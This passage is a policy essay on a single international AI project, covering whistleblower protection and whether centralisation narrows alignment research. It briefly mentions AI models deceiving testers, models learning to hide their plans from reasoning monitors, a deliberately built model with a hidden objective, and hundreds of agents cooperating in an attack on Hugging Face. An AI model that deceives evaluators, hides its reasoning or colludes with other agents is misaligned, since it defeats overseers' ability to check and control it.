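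The OPCW dispute was about science, so it is closer to what might happen in an AI project. In 2019 the organisation reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. Two inspectors who had worked on the case objected. One, Ian Henderson, had written an engineering assessment in which he reached a different view of how two gas cylinders got there. The other complained that officials had made misleading changes to the draft of an earlier report. Both said that managers had left out or misrepresented evidence and had not dealt with their objections. Leaked copies of the assessment and internal emails then became public.

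The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, stood by the report. In February 2020 he published an inquiry that found both men had deliberately breached their duty of confidentiality. He said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to the OPCW, Henderson had only a minor supporting role and the other man left before most of the analysis. The inspectors' supporters reply that the organisation punished experts for reporting that it had suppressed a scientific disagreement.

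The OPCW inspectors' main complaint was that their employer had drawn the wrong conclusion about Douma and hidden how much its experts disagreed, not that it had committed a crime. Such complaints are likely to be common in alignment research, and employees who make them can't rely on rules written for reports of corruption. The OPCW also decided which information was confidential, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Whoever was right about Douma, outsiders could have judged better if the OPCW had published the inspectors' objections and its reasons for rejecting them.

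### When the information is classified

An employee of a secret project has fewer choices. In the United States, she can usually take classified evidence to an inspector general or, under certain procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress. If she gives it to a journalist, she may be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. A human rights court may give whistleblowers more protection. In *Bucur and Toma v Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated an intelligence officer's right to free speech by convicting him for exposing illegal telephone tapping.

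Company staff could also lose some of their protection when their employer takes on secret government work, even if their own jobs stay the same. The EU's whistleblower directive does not override laws on classified information. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

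A government can also punish an employee by withdrawing her security clearance. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals may not review the reasons for denying a clearance. An international project that relied on the host's clearances would give the host an easy way to remove people. In the early 1950s, the UN similarly dismissed American staff who had refused to answer the US government's questions about communism. Its tribunal ordered compensation for eleven of them. Despite American objections, the International Court of Justice held in 1954 that the UN had to pay, but not all of the eleven got their jobs back.

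Compartmentalisation makes the problem worse by reducing the number of people who know enough to complain. Suppose ten people in an open laboratory know about a danger, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 89 per cent. If only two people know, that chance falls to 36 per cent. If fear of retaliation also cuts each person's chance of reporting to 5 per cent, it falls to about 10 per cent. To receive as many warnings as an open company, a secret project would therefore need to protect whistleblowers better.

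### What a treaty could add

The dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an American project would be a good start. She would open it to contractors and let employees appeal the panel's decision. It would suit technical disagreements like the one at the OPCW, because the panel would have to consider the science even if no one had broken a rule.

A surrogate would protect the employee's anonymity less well in a compartmentalised project. If only six people know that a monitor doesn't work, their manager will have a good idea who complained. The panel would also be weaker than it looks, because she suggests that members of the project's own audit team sit on it. In an international project, the surrogate and most of the panel could instead be cleared reviewers nominated and paid by the member states.

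She also wants an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An international project could send such a warning to every member government at once, so that the host could not withhold it.

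If the channel failed, an employee would need an outside tribunal. The project could accept the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction, as the OPCW does, but the treaty should add some powers. Judges with clearances would need the power to read secret evidence and hear witnesses. They should be able to review any refusal to protect a whistleblower, which would close the gap that defeated Wasserstrom. They should also be able to review any withdrawal of a clearance. California's rule on the burden of proof would be worth copying. The tribunal should also be able to order the project to keep the employee on full pay until it decides, since winning after seven years would help her little.

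The treaty could also let staff disclose a danger to any member state. If the host government wanted to hide a problem, an engineer could go to the Dutch or Japanese government. This would draw on the members' distrust of each other, but a government might use a report to embarrass a rival or learn a valuable technique. The Douma dispute became part of the wider quarrel between Russia and the West, and Henderson presented his objections by video at a meeting that Russia had organised for members of the UN Security Council. To limit such misuse, each state could appoint a cleared officer who would receive reports and have to pass them to the other members within a few days.

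A right to work elsewhere is the hardest protection to provide. The treaty could ban MAGIC's non-compete clauses and let former staff discuss safety problems with approved reviewers, but they would still have no other frontier laboratory to join. A federated project would at least have other laboratories, and the treaty could entitle a whistleblower to transfer to one with a different funder, with her salary and a share of computing power. The project could also borrow many of its researchers from universities, as CERN does. A borrowed researcher would have a job to return to, although her home government might recall her if she embarrassed it.

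## Whether a single institution narrows alignment research

A researcher whose employer drops her project needs somewhere else to pursue it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it broke up the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained that he had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to work on much the same problems.

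If OpenAI had been the only frontier laboratory, Leike would have had to continue his research without a frontier model after he left. But his move to a competitor also left both laboratories relying on similar ideas, so it is weaker evidence of variety than it seems. Whether a single project would narrow alignment research depends on how well separate laboratories spread their effort across different approaches, and on whether one institution could deliberately do the same.

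### How to divide researchers between methods

Philosophers of science have studied this problem with simple models. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who can decide what every scientist in the country works on. Suppose the evidence in 1787 slightly favours phlogiston, an old theory of burning, until one experiment by Antoine Lavoisier tips it the other way. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch at once and nobody is left to develop the other one. The monarch would rather have some chemists working on each. Kitcher thinks dividing them can be better even when one theory looks much worse. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents could not move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory that they did, which turned out to be right.

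Kitcher then works out how many people each method should get. In his simplest case, a method with *n* people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here *p* is its chance with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. With *N* people to divide between two methods, the best number for the more promising one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, *k* is 0.05, and the two methods have long-run chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3. By the formula, the best split is about 57 people on the better method and 43 on the worse one. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is the sum of their chances. That sum is 0.83, compared with 0.60 if everyone uses the better method. If each extra person helps much less, with *k* at 0.005, everyone should use the better method.

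Some research achieves little until enough people are working on it. In Kitcher's model, whether a central planner should split such research between two methods depends on how many people each method needs to reach its full chance of success. If each needs less than half the workforce, the planner can fully staff both. If one method would need everyone, the planner should back only the more promising one. Alignment research that requires training a frontier model is probably closer to this second case, while much theoretical work needs only a few people.

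The head of a single international project would be the closest real equivalent of Kitcher's monarch, but would lack the monarch's "unerring eye" for the merits of theories. Kitcher also shows that a community can do well without a monarch if its members compete for a prize. Each scientist compares the methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people who would be working on it. In the example with 100 researchers, about 72 would end up on the better method and 28 on the other, and the community's chance of success would be 0.81, close to the best possible.

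Competition works less well if a method needs many people to get started, because nobody gains by switching to it alone. A laboratory director who can move a whole group solves this problem, so Kitcher sees some value in "local autocracy". This is a reason to have several laboratories that are each large enough to change direction alone, but the laboratories could have one owner or many.

Kitcher also assumes, in his main example, that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody finds it. Alignment researchers can't yet do this, so a director could fund the right mix of approaches and still choose the wrong result.

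### Running projects in parallel

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959; journal version 1961), Nelson asked a similar question about American Air Force projects. He proposed running competing projects through the early, cheaper stages of development and then choosing between them. This makes most sense when the project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the final system. RAND, the research organisation that published his memorandum, adds in its summary that the early work must also reduce the uncertainty substantially.

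Alignment clearly meets Nelson's conditions on the size of the advance and the uncertainty. It meets the condition on cost for methods that researchers can try on small models. It is doubtful that alignment meets RAND's condition, because a method that works on a small model may fail on one capable enough to deceive its testers. A manager who dropped four of five approaches after testing them on small models might drop the only one that would have worked on more capable models.

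The Manhattan Project ran parallel lines of research inside one secret institution. It built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium. At Los Alamos, most of the early effort went into a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another, while a small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that the gun would not work with plutonium, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion.

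So a monopoly can keep people working on an unfashionable approach until that approach is needed. But Los Alamos learned from a clear physical measurement that its favourite design had failed. It also had almost unlimited money, so it could easily afford to keep Neddermeyer's group.

### One agenda or five

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single alignment agenda would succeed with probability 0.30 if it received the whole research budget. A funder could instead split the budget equally among five agendas whose successes are independent. If each has a 0.10 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If each has a 0.06 chance, that probability is about 0.27. The two policies are equally likely to produce a success when each of the five agendas has a chance of about 0.07.

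In the 0.06 case, the chance of success is proportional to funding, since 0.06 is a fifth of 0.30. Splitting the budget is then slightly worse, because two agendas sometimes succeed when one would have been enough. But splitting is better if the first fifth of the budget gives even a quarter of the chance that the whole budget would give. If an agenda can't do anything useful without a frontier-sized training run, a fifth of the budget may achieve almost nothing, which would make splitting a mistake.

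This assumes that the agendas fail independently. Suppose instead that all five rely on one assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning, and fail if it is false. Each agenda can still have a 0.10 chance of success, but they are now more likely to succeed or fail together.

| How the budget is used | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|
| One agenda gets everything | 0.30 |
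| Five independent agendas, 0.10 each | 0.41 |
| Five independent agendas, 0.06 each | 0.27 |
| Five agendas, 0.10 each, with a 0.5 chance that a shared assumption is false | 0.34 |
| Five agendas, 0.10 each, with a 0.7 chance that a shared assumption is false | 0.26 |
| Five copies of one agenda that succeed or fail together, 0.10 each | 0.10 |

Splitting the research among several laboratories is better than concentrating it in one until the chance that their shared assumption is false reaches about 0.6. But five laboratories that all copy one another are much worse than one well-funded laboratory, because they pay five times for the same experiment.

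Someone also has to recognise which agenda succeeded. If five teams all claim success and the judges choose correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the 0.41 chance of success falls to 0.29. A single agenda needs checking too, but nobody has to choose between rival claims. Funding better ways to test alignment may therefore be worth more than funding a sixth agenda.

None of these numbers depends on who owns the laboratories. The case for separate institutions is that a single management may stop funding ideas it doesn't believe in.

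### Giving up too early

Researchers who share everything may also reach agreement too soon. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how social networks affect which beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon, a field called network epistemology (Zollman 2025). His best-known results, from 2007 and 2010, come from simulations of scientists choosing between two treatments. The scientists know how well the old treatment works, but they can only learn that the new one is slightly better by using it. Each scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better, then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

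If the new treatment does badly by chance in early trials, scientists who hear about every trial may all abandon it, and nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. When Zollman arranged the scientists in a ring, so that each heard only from two neighbours, they took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better treatment.

Zollman thinks something like this happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients. Most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause until the early 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea. They later won a Nobel Prize for it.

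Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) ran the same kind of model with other settings and found that Zollman's result was not robust. Less communication helped only when learning was hard because there were few scientists, they collected little data, or the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, more communication was better or made little difference. In their preprint (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner 2016), they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract omits this phrase.

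Other research gives reasons to doubt that isolation helps. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) describes simulated researchers who kept choosing the worse option in small groups cut off from the main community. Most of the paper's connected networks never settled on the wrong answer, which it attributes to the size of those networks.

Alignment may still be one of the hard cases, because there are few leading laboratories and their experiments are difficult to interpret. So the reply to Zollman weakens his result less here than it would in cancer research, for example. But his result is a poor defence of secrecy, because it would be odd to keep people ignorant just so that they make different mistakes.

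Zollman found that stubbornness can also preserve variety. Scientists who could all see one another's results did well if some kept testing an option after most of their colleagues had dropped it. Combining stubbornness with poor communication was worse, because the scientists could disagree for too long. A laboratory with its own guaranteed budget would be stubborn in the useful sense, because it could still read everyone else's results.

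A single employer might also make researchers want to agree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) extends models of this kind by giving researchers a preference for doing what their colleagues do. This makes them less likely to choose the better option, sometimes because they follow the group even when they believe it is wrong. Conformity helps only in special cases, such as when copying other people's choices is the only way to learn what they know. The models don't include a boss, but a researcher whose promotion depends on using the leaders' favourite method has an extra reason to conform.

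### What happened in biomedical research

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) studies real scientists rather than the imaginary ones in these models. It checks 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene against a large set of experiments done by robots. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results showed an effect in the same direction. About 56 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with 50 per cent for random matches.

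To study the effect of centralisation, they took 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported and for which the robots' experiments had also shown a consistent effect. They called a research community centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on a claim. They also measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references.

Danchev and colleagues found that the odds of replication at the most centralised end of their scale were 0.36 times those at the least centralised end. On their scales for shared authors and shared methods, the odds were about six times higher at the most independent end than at the least independent end. When they put all their measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the other measures. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities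 had a predicted chance of replication about 45 per cent higher than those from centralised ones. However many papers supported it, a claim studied only by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper.

Two findings about the same claim also agreed more often when their papers had overlapping authors (98.9 per cent of pairs) than when the teams were separate (88.9 per cent). The robots' results make it unlikely that the overlapping teams were just more careful.

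The study by Danchev and colleagues is the best large-scale evidence that independent teams produce more reliable science, but it doesn't prove that centralisation makes findings less reliable. Outside teams may prefer to study effects that are strong and easy to reproduce, in which case those claims would have replicated anyway. The study also measured centralisation by who wrote the papers, not who paid for them, so an international project with many independent teams could count as less centralised than five companies whose alignment papers all came from the same small group of authors.

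They accept that some work, such as the Human Genome Project, needs centralisation. People who have worked together before also produce more and get funding more easily. A single project might therefore publish more alignment research than separate laboratories would, but more of it might be wrong. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the robots to identify which results are wrong.

### Gofman and Tamplin

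The US Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of two of its researchers shows what may happen when research results threaten the main purpose of the institution that funds them. The Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1963 it started a programme on the health effects of radiation at the Livermore weapons laboratory and put John Gofman, a chemist and doctor, in charge. Arthur Tamplin led one of Gofman's groups.

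*Fallout over Radiation*, a chapter in a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the dispute from 1969 on. Another scientist, Ernest Sternglass, had blamed fallout from nuclear tests for a very large number of infant deaths. Tamplin argued that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold, but that fallout might still have caused up to 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. The Atomic Energy Commission liked his criticism of Sternglass but not his own estimate. John Totter, who ran its biology division, suggested that Tamplin publish the estimate separately in a more technical journal. Tamplin refused, and the Commission did not stop him from publishing.

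Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 more cancer cases each year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They first asked for limits at least ten times lower, then for a limit of zero.

The Commission had serious objections. Gofman and Tamplin had no new data and assumed that small doses over a long time were as harmful per unit as large sudden ones. They also assumed a dose that the whole population could not receive, because the limit applied at the boundaries of power plants. One commissioner estimated that the plants then running or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. Many radiation experts agreed with the Commission. It also argued its case in public, for example in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1970).

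The commissioners considered requiring their laboratories' scientists to get public statements approved in advance, but decided it was better for other scientists to criticise them. Roger Batzel, Livermore's associate director, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper. Tamplin's staff then fell from twelve people to one. The Commission blamed budget cuts, other priorities and the group's low productivity, and Batzel said that seven of the staff had transferred by mutual agreement. Gofman lost only two of his twelve staff and did not regard this as punishment.

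*Fallout over Radiation* concludes that the cut to Tamplin's group was "retaliatory in intent and effect", because it was much larger than other cuts at the laboratory and the Commission barely tried to show that his work justified it. This conclusion is more convincing because the same chapter also criticizes both Tamplin and Gofman. It calls their estimates implausible, and reports that Gofman accused officials of lacking "a shred of honesty" and wrote letters so abusive that Livermore's director told him to stop or leave.

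The critics were useful even though they had overstated their case. The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In 1972 the Academy's committee estimated that if everyone received the permitted dose, it would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. This was lower than Gofman and Tamplin's figures but still substantial. Calabrese says in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that the dispute significantly changed how the United States and other countries assess cancer risks.

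In 1971 the Commission also proposed new targets for power plants that would in effect cut the public's permitted exposure a hundredfold. Its regulatory staff had wanted tighter limits before the dispute began, but had met strong opposition inside the Commission and from Congress, which public pressure helped to overcome. So the institution did contain people with different views, but they needed outsiders' help to win.

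Losing his staff did little to silence Tamplin because, as the Commission pointed out, his argument relied on published data. Gofman also had a professorship at Berkeley to return to. An alignment team that depended on its employer's computing power would be much easier to stop.

### How varied alignment research is now

Alignment researchers already pursue many different ideas, but the field is small. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, an annual survey by volunteers on the forum LessWrong, lists dozens of agendas, including attempts to read models' internal computations, to control untrusted models, to have AI systems debate each other, and to prove mathematically that a system will stay within limits. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. If they were divided evenly among 60 agendas, each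 would have ten people, which may be enough to develop a theory but not to do much work on frontier models.

The leading companies put their effort into a narrower range. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. It found few or no papers in three areas, and did not expect the companies to gain much more reason to work on them:

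- **Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.
- **Multi-agent safety** concerns what happens when many AI systems interact.
- **Safety by design** means building a different kind of system that is safer from the start.

The forecast about model organisms soon proved wrong. Anthropic's model with a hidden objective was a model organism, and the company has since built others. The warning about multi-agent safety looks more accurate after hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Safety by design remains the hardest of these areas for a company to support, since the company might have to replace the product it sells.

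Despite these differences, the companies all train large language models and then adjust them with rewards based on human or AI judgements. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an important early version of this method together in 2017, and it spread through the industry. The 2025 paper in favour of keeping models' written reasoning readable had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which suggests that researchers at all three hoped to rely on monitoring that reasoning. If models learn to hide their plans from it, several companies will lose an important safeguard at about the same time.

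This similarity can arise without copying. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that scientific problems and many possible approaches to them are often public knowledge. Companies that read the same papers, hire similar people and sell similar products may well choose the same method independently.

The laboratories disagree more about how to check a model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and decided to make them a lower priority. In the same month, Anthropic reported that auditors had used sparse autoencoders to help find the hidden objective in its experiment. A single laboratory might have dropped the tool after the first result or never run the comparison that exposed its weakness. With two laboratories, other researchers could see both results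 and decide when the tool was worth using.

The claim that many companies share one approach is therefore about right for how they build and train models, but too strong for how they study them. In the terms of the worked example, the companies assume that a large language model of roughly the current kind can be made safe. Better checks might show that this assumption is false, but they would not supply an alternative.

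### Who pays for other approaches

Some alternatives come from people who leave large laboratories. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. That year, Paul Christiano, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to explain what a model is doing. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion within three months but published no technical research in its first year, so outsiders could not tell whether it had a new approach to alignment.

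Bengio started the non-profit LawZero in 2025 with about $30 million. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. This differs sharply from the companies' approach. LawZero's initial budget was also much smaller than Sutskever's. New institutions add variety, but investors give far more to those that might eventually sell something.

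Non-profits depend on a small number of donors. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety has long been Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. That range is quite broad, but many researchers would be in trouble if this one funder changed its mind. Researchers saw this risk in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and a large new charitable fund collapsed too.

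Governments have begun to pay for other approaches. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on using mathematical proofs to keep AI within safe limits. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project's research agenda includes interpretability, economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined, which raised the total to £27 million. In February 2026 the project announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

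The Alignment Project is encouraging for supporters of a single institution, because one organisation chose a varied set of projects and included fields that AI companies seldom hire from. But it does not control its researchers, who keep their university jobs and can apply elsewhere next time. Its grants, mostly up to £1 million, are also too small to pay for training a frontier model. An international project that gave the same researchers access to such a model would expand what they could try, provided they remained free to disagree with the project.

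### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could soon do much of alignment research. OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run many copies of it. This could ease the shortage of people, and an agenda that now has ten researchers might have the equivalent of thousands.

But many copies of one model may produce fewer distinct ideas than their number suggests. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked a language model for 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics and found that only about 200 per topic were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the best AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Newer models may do better, and researchers can assign a different starting point to each copy, though someone has to choose the starting points.

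Using models from several companies would help less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These were test questions, not research projects, but an automated researcher and reviewer that share a blind spot are a serious worry for alignment.

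AI systems already do some of both jobs, as in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A single project would probably increase the similarity if all its teams used the same in-house model. It could avoid this by keeping several differently trained models for research, but they would be expensive, and its leaders would be tempted to give every team the best one.

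There is also a good argument that a single project need not narrow research. Automated researchers may make ideas so easy to test that nobody has to choose between agendas as early as they do now. A project with enough computing power could give a thousand unpopular ideas a short trial. The main limit would then be judging the results, and if the same model judged them all, it could reject the same good idea every time.

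### What a project without products could fund

A company has to release products, which limits the alignment research it can support. Making a model more helpful or harder to misuse improves something the company can sell, but working on a new kind of system does not. That work may take ten years, and the company may not survive that long if its competitors keep releasing better models. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" suggests that even a promise of a fifth of the available computing power may not protect research from these pressures.

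A single international project could fund such work without expecting a return, and could also avoid some waste. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that competing firms may duplicate each other's research more than is worthwhile. Some duplication is useful because it makes success more likely, but firms don't account for their rivals' wasted effort. In alignment, where many failures go unpublished, several companies may each be spending months on a method that another has already found useless.

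This is a strong argument for public funding but a weaker one for a monopoly. Governments could fund neglected agendas at universities and independent laboratories, and require companies to give the researchers computing power. These researchers would still depend on companies for access to the best models, which a single project could provide. But the project would have to give that access to people whose work might show that its main approach was unsafe. The Atomic Energy Commission struggled to support its critics even when they needed only their salaries and a few staff.

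A project without products could still have deadlines. Member governments might want a useful system before the next election, or fear that another country was building one in secret. The Manhattan Project sold nothing, but after Los Alamos committed to implosion in 1944, its leaders had little time for work that would not help finish the bomb. Edward Teller preferred to work on a hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer let him lead a small group on it while others took over the calculations he had neglected. This was generous in wartime, but Oppenheimer was probably more willing to allow it because Teller wanted to build a bigger bomb than he would have been if Teller had been looking for reasons to stop building bombs.
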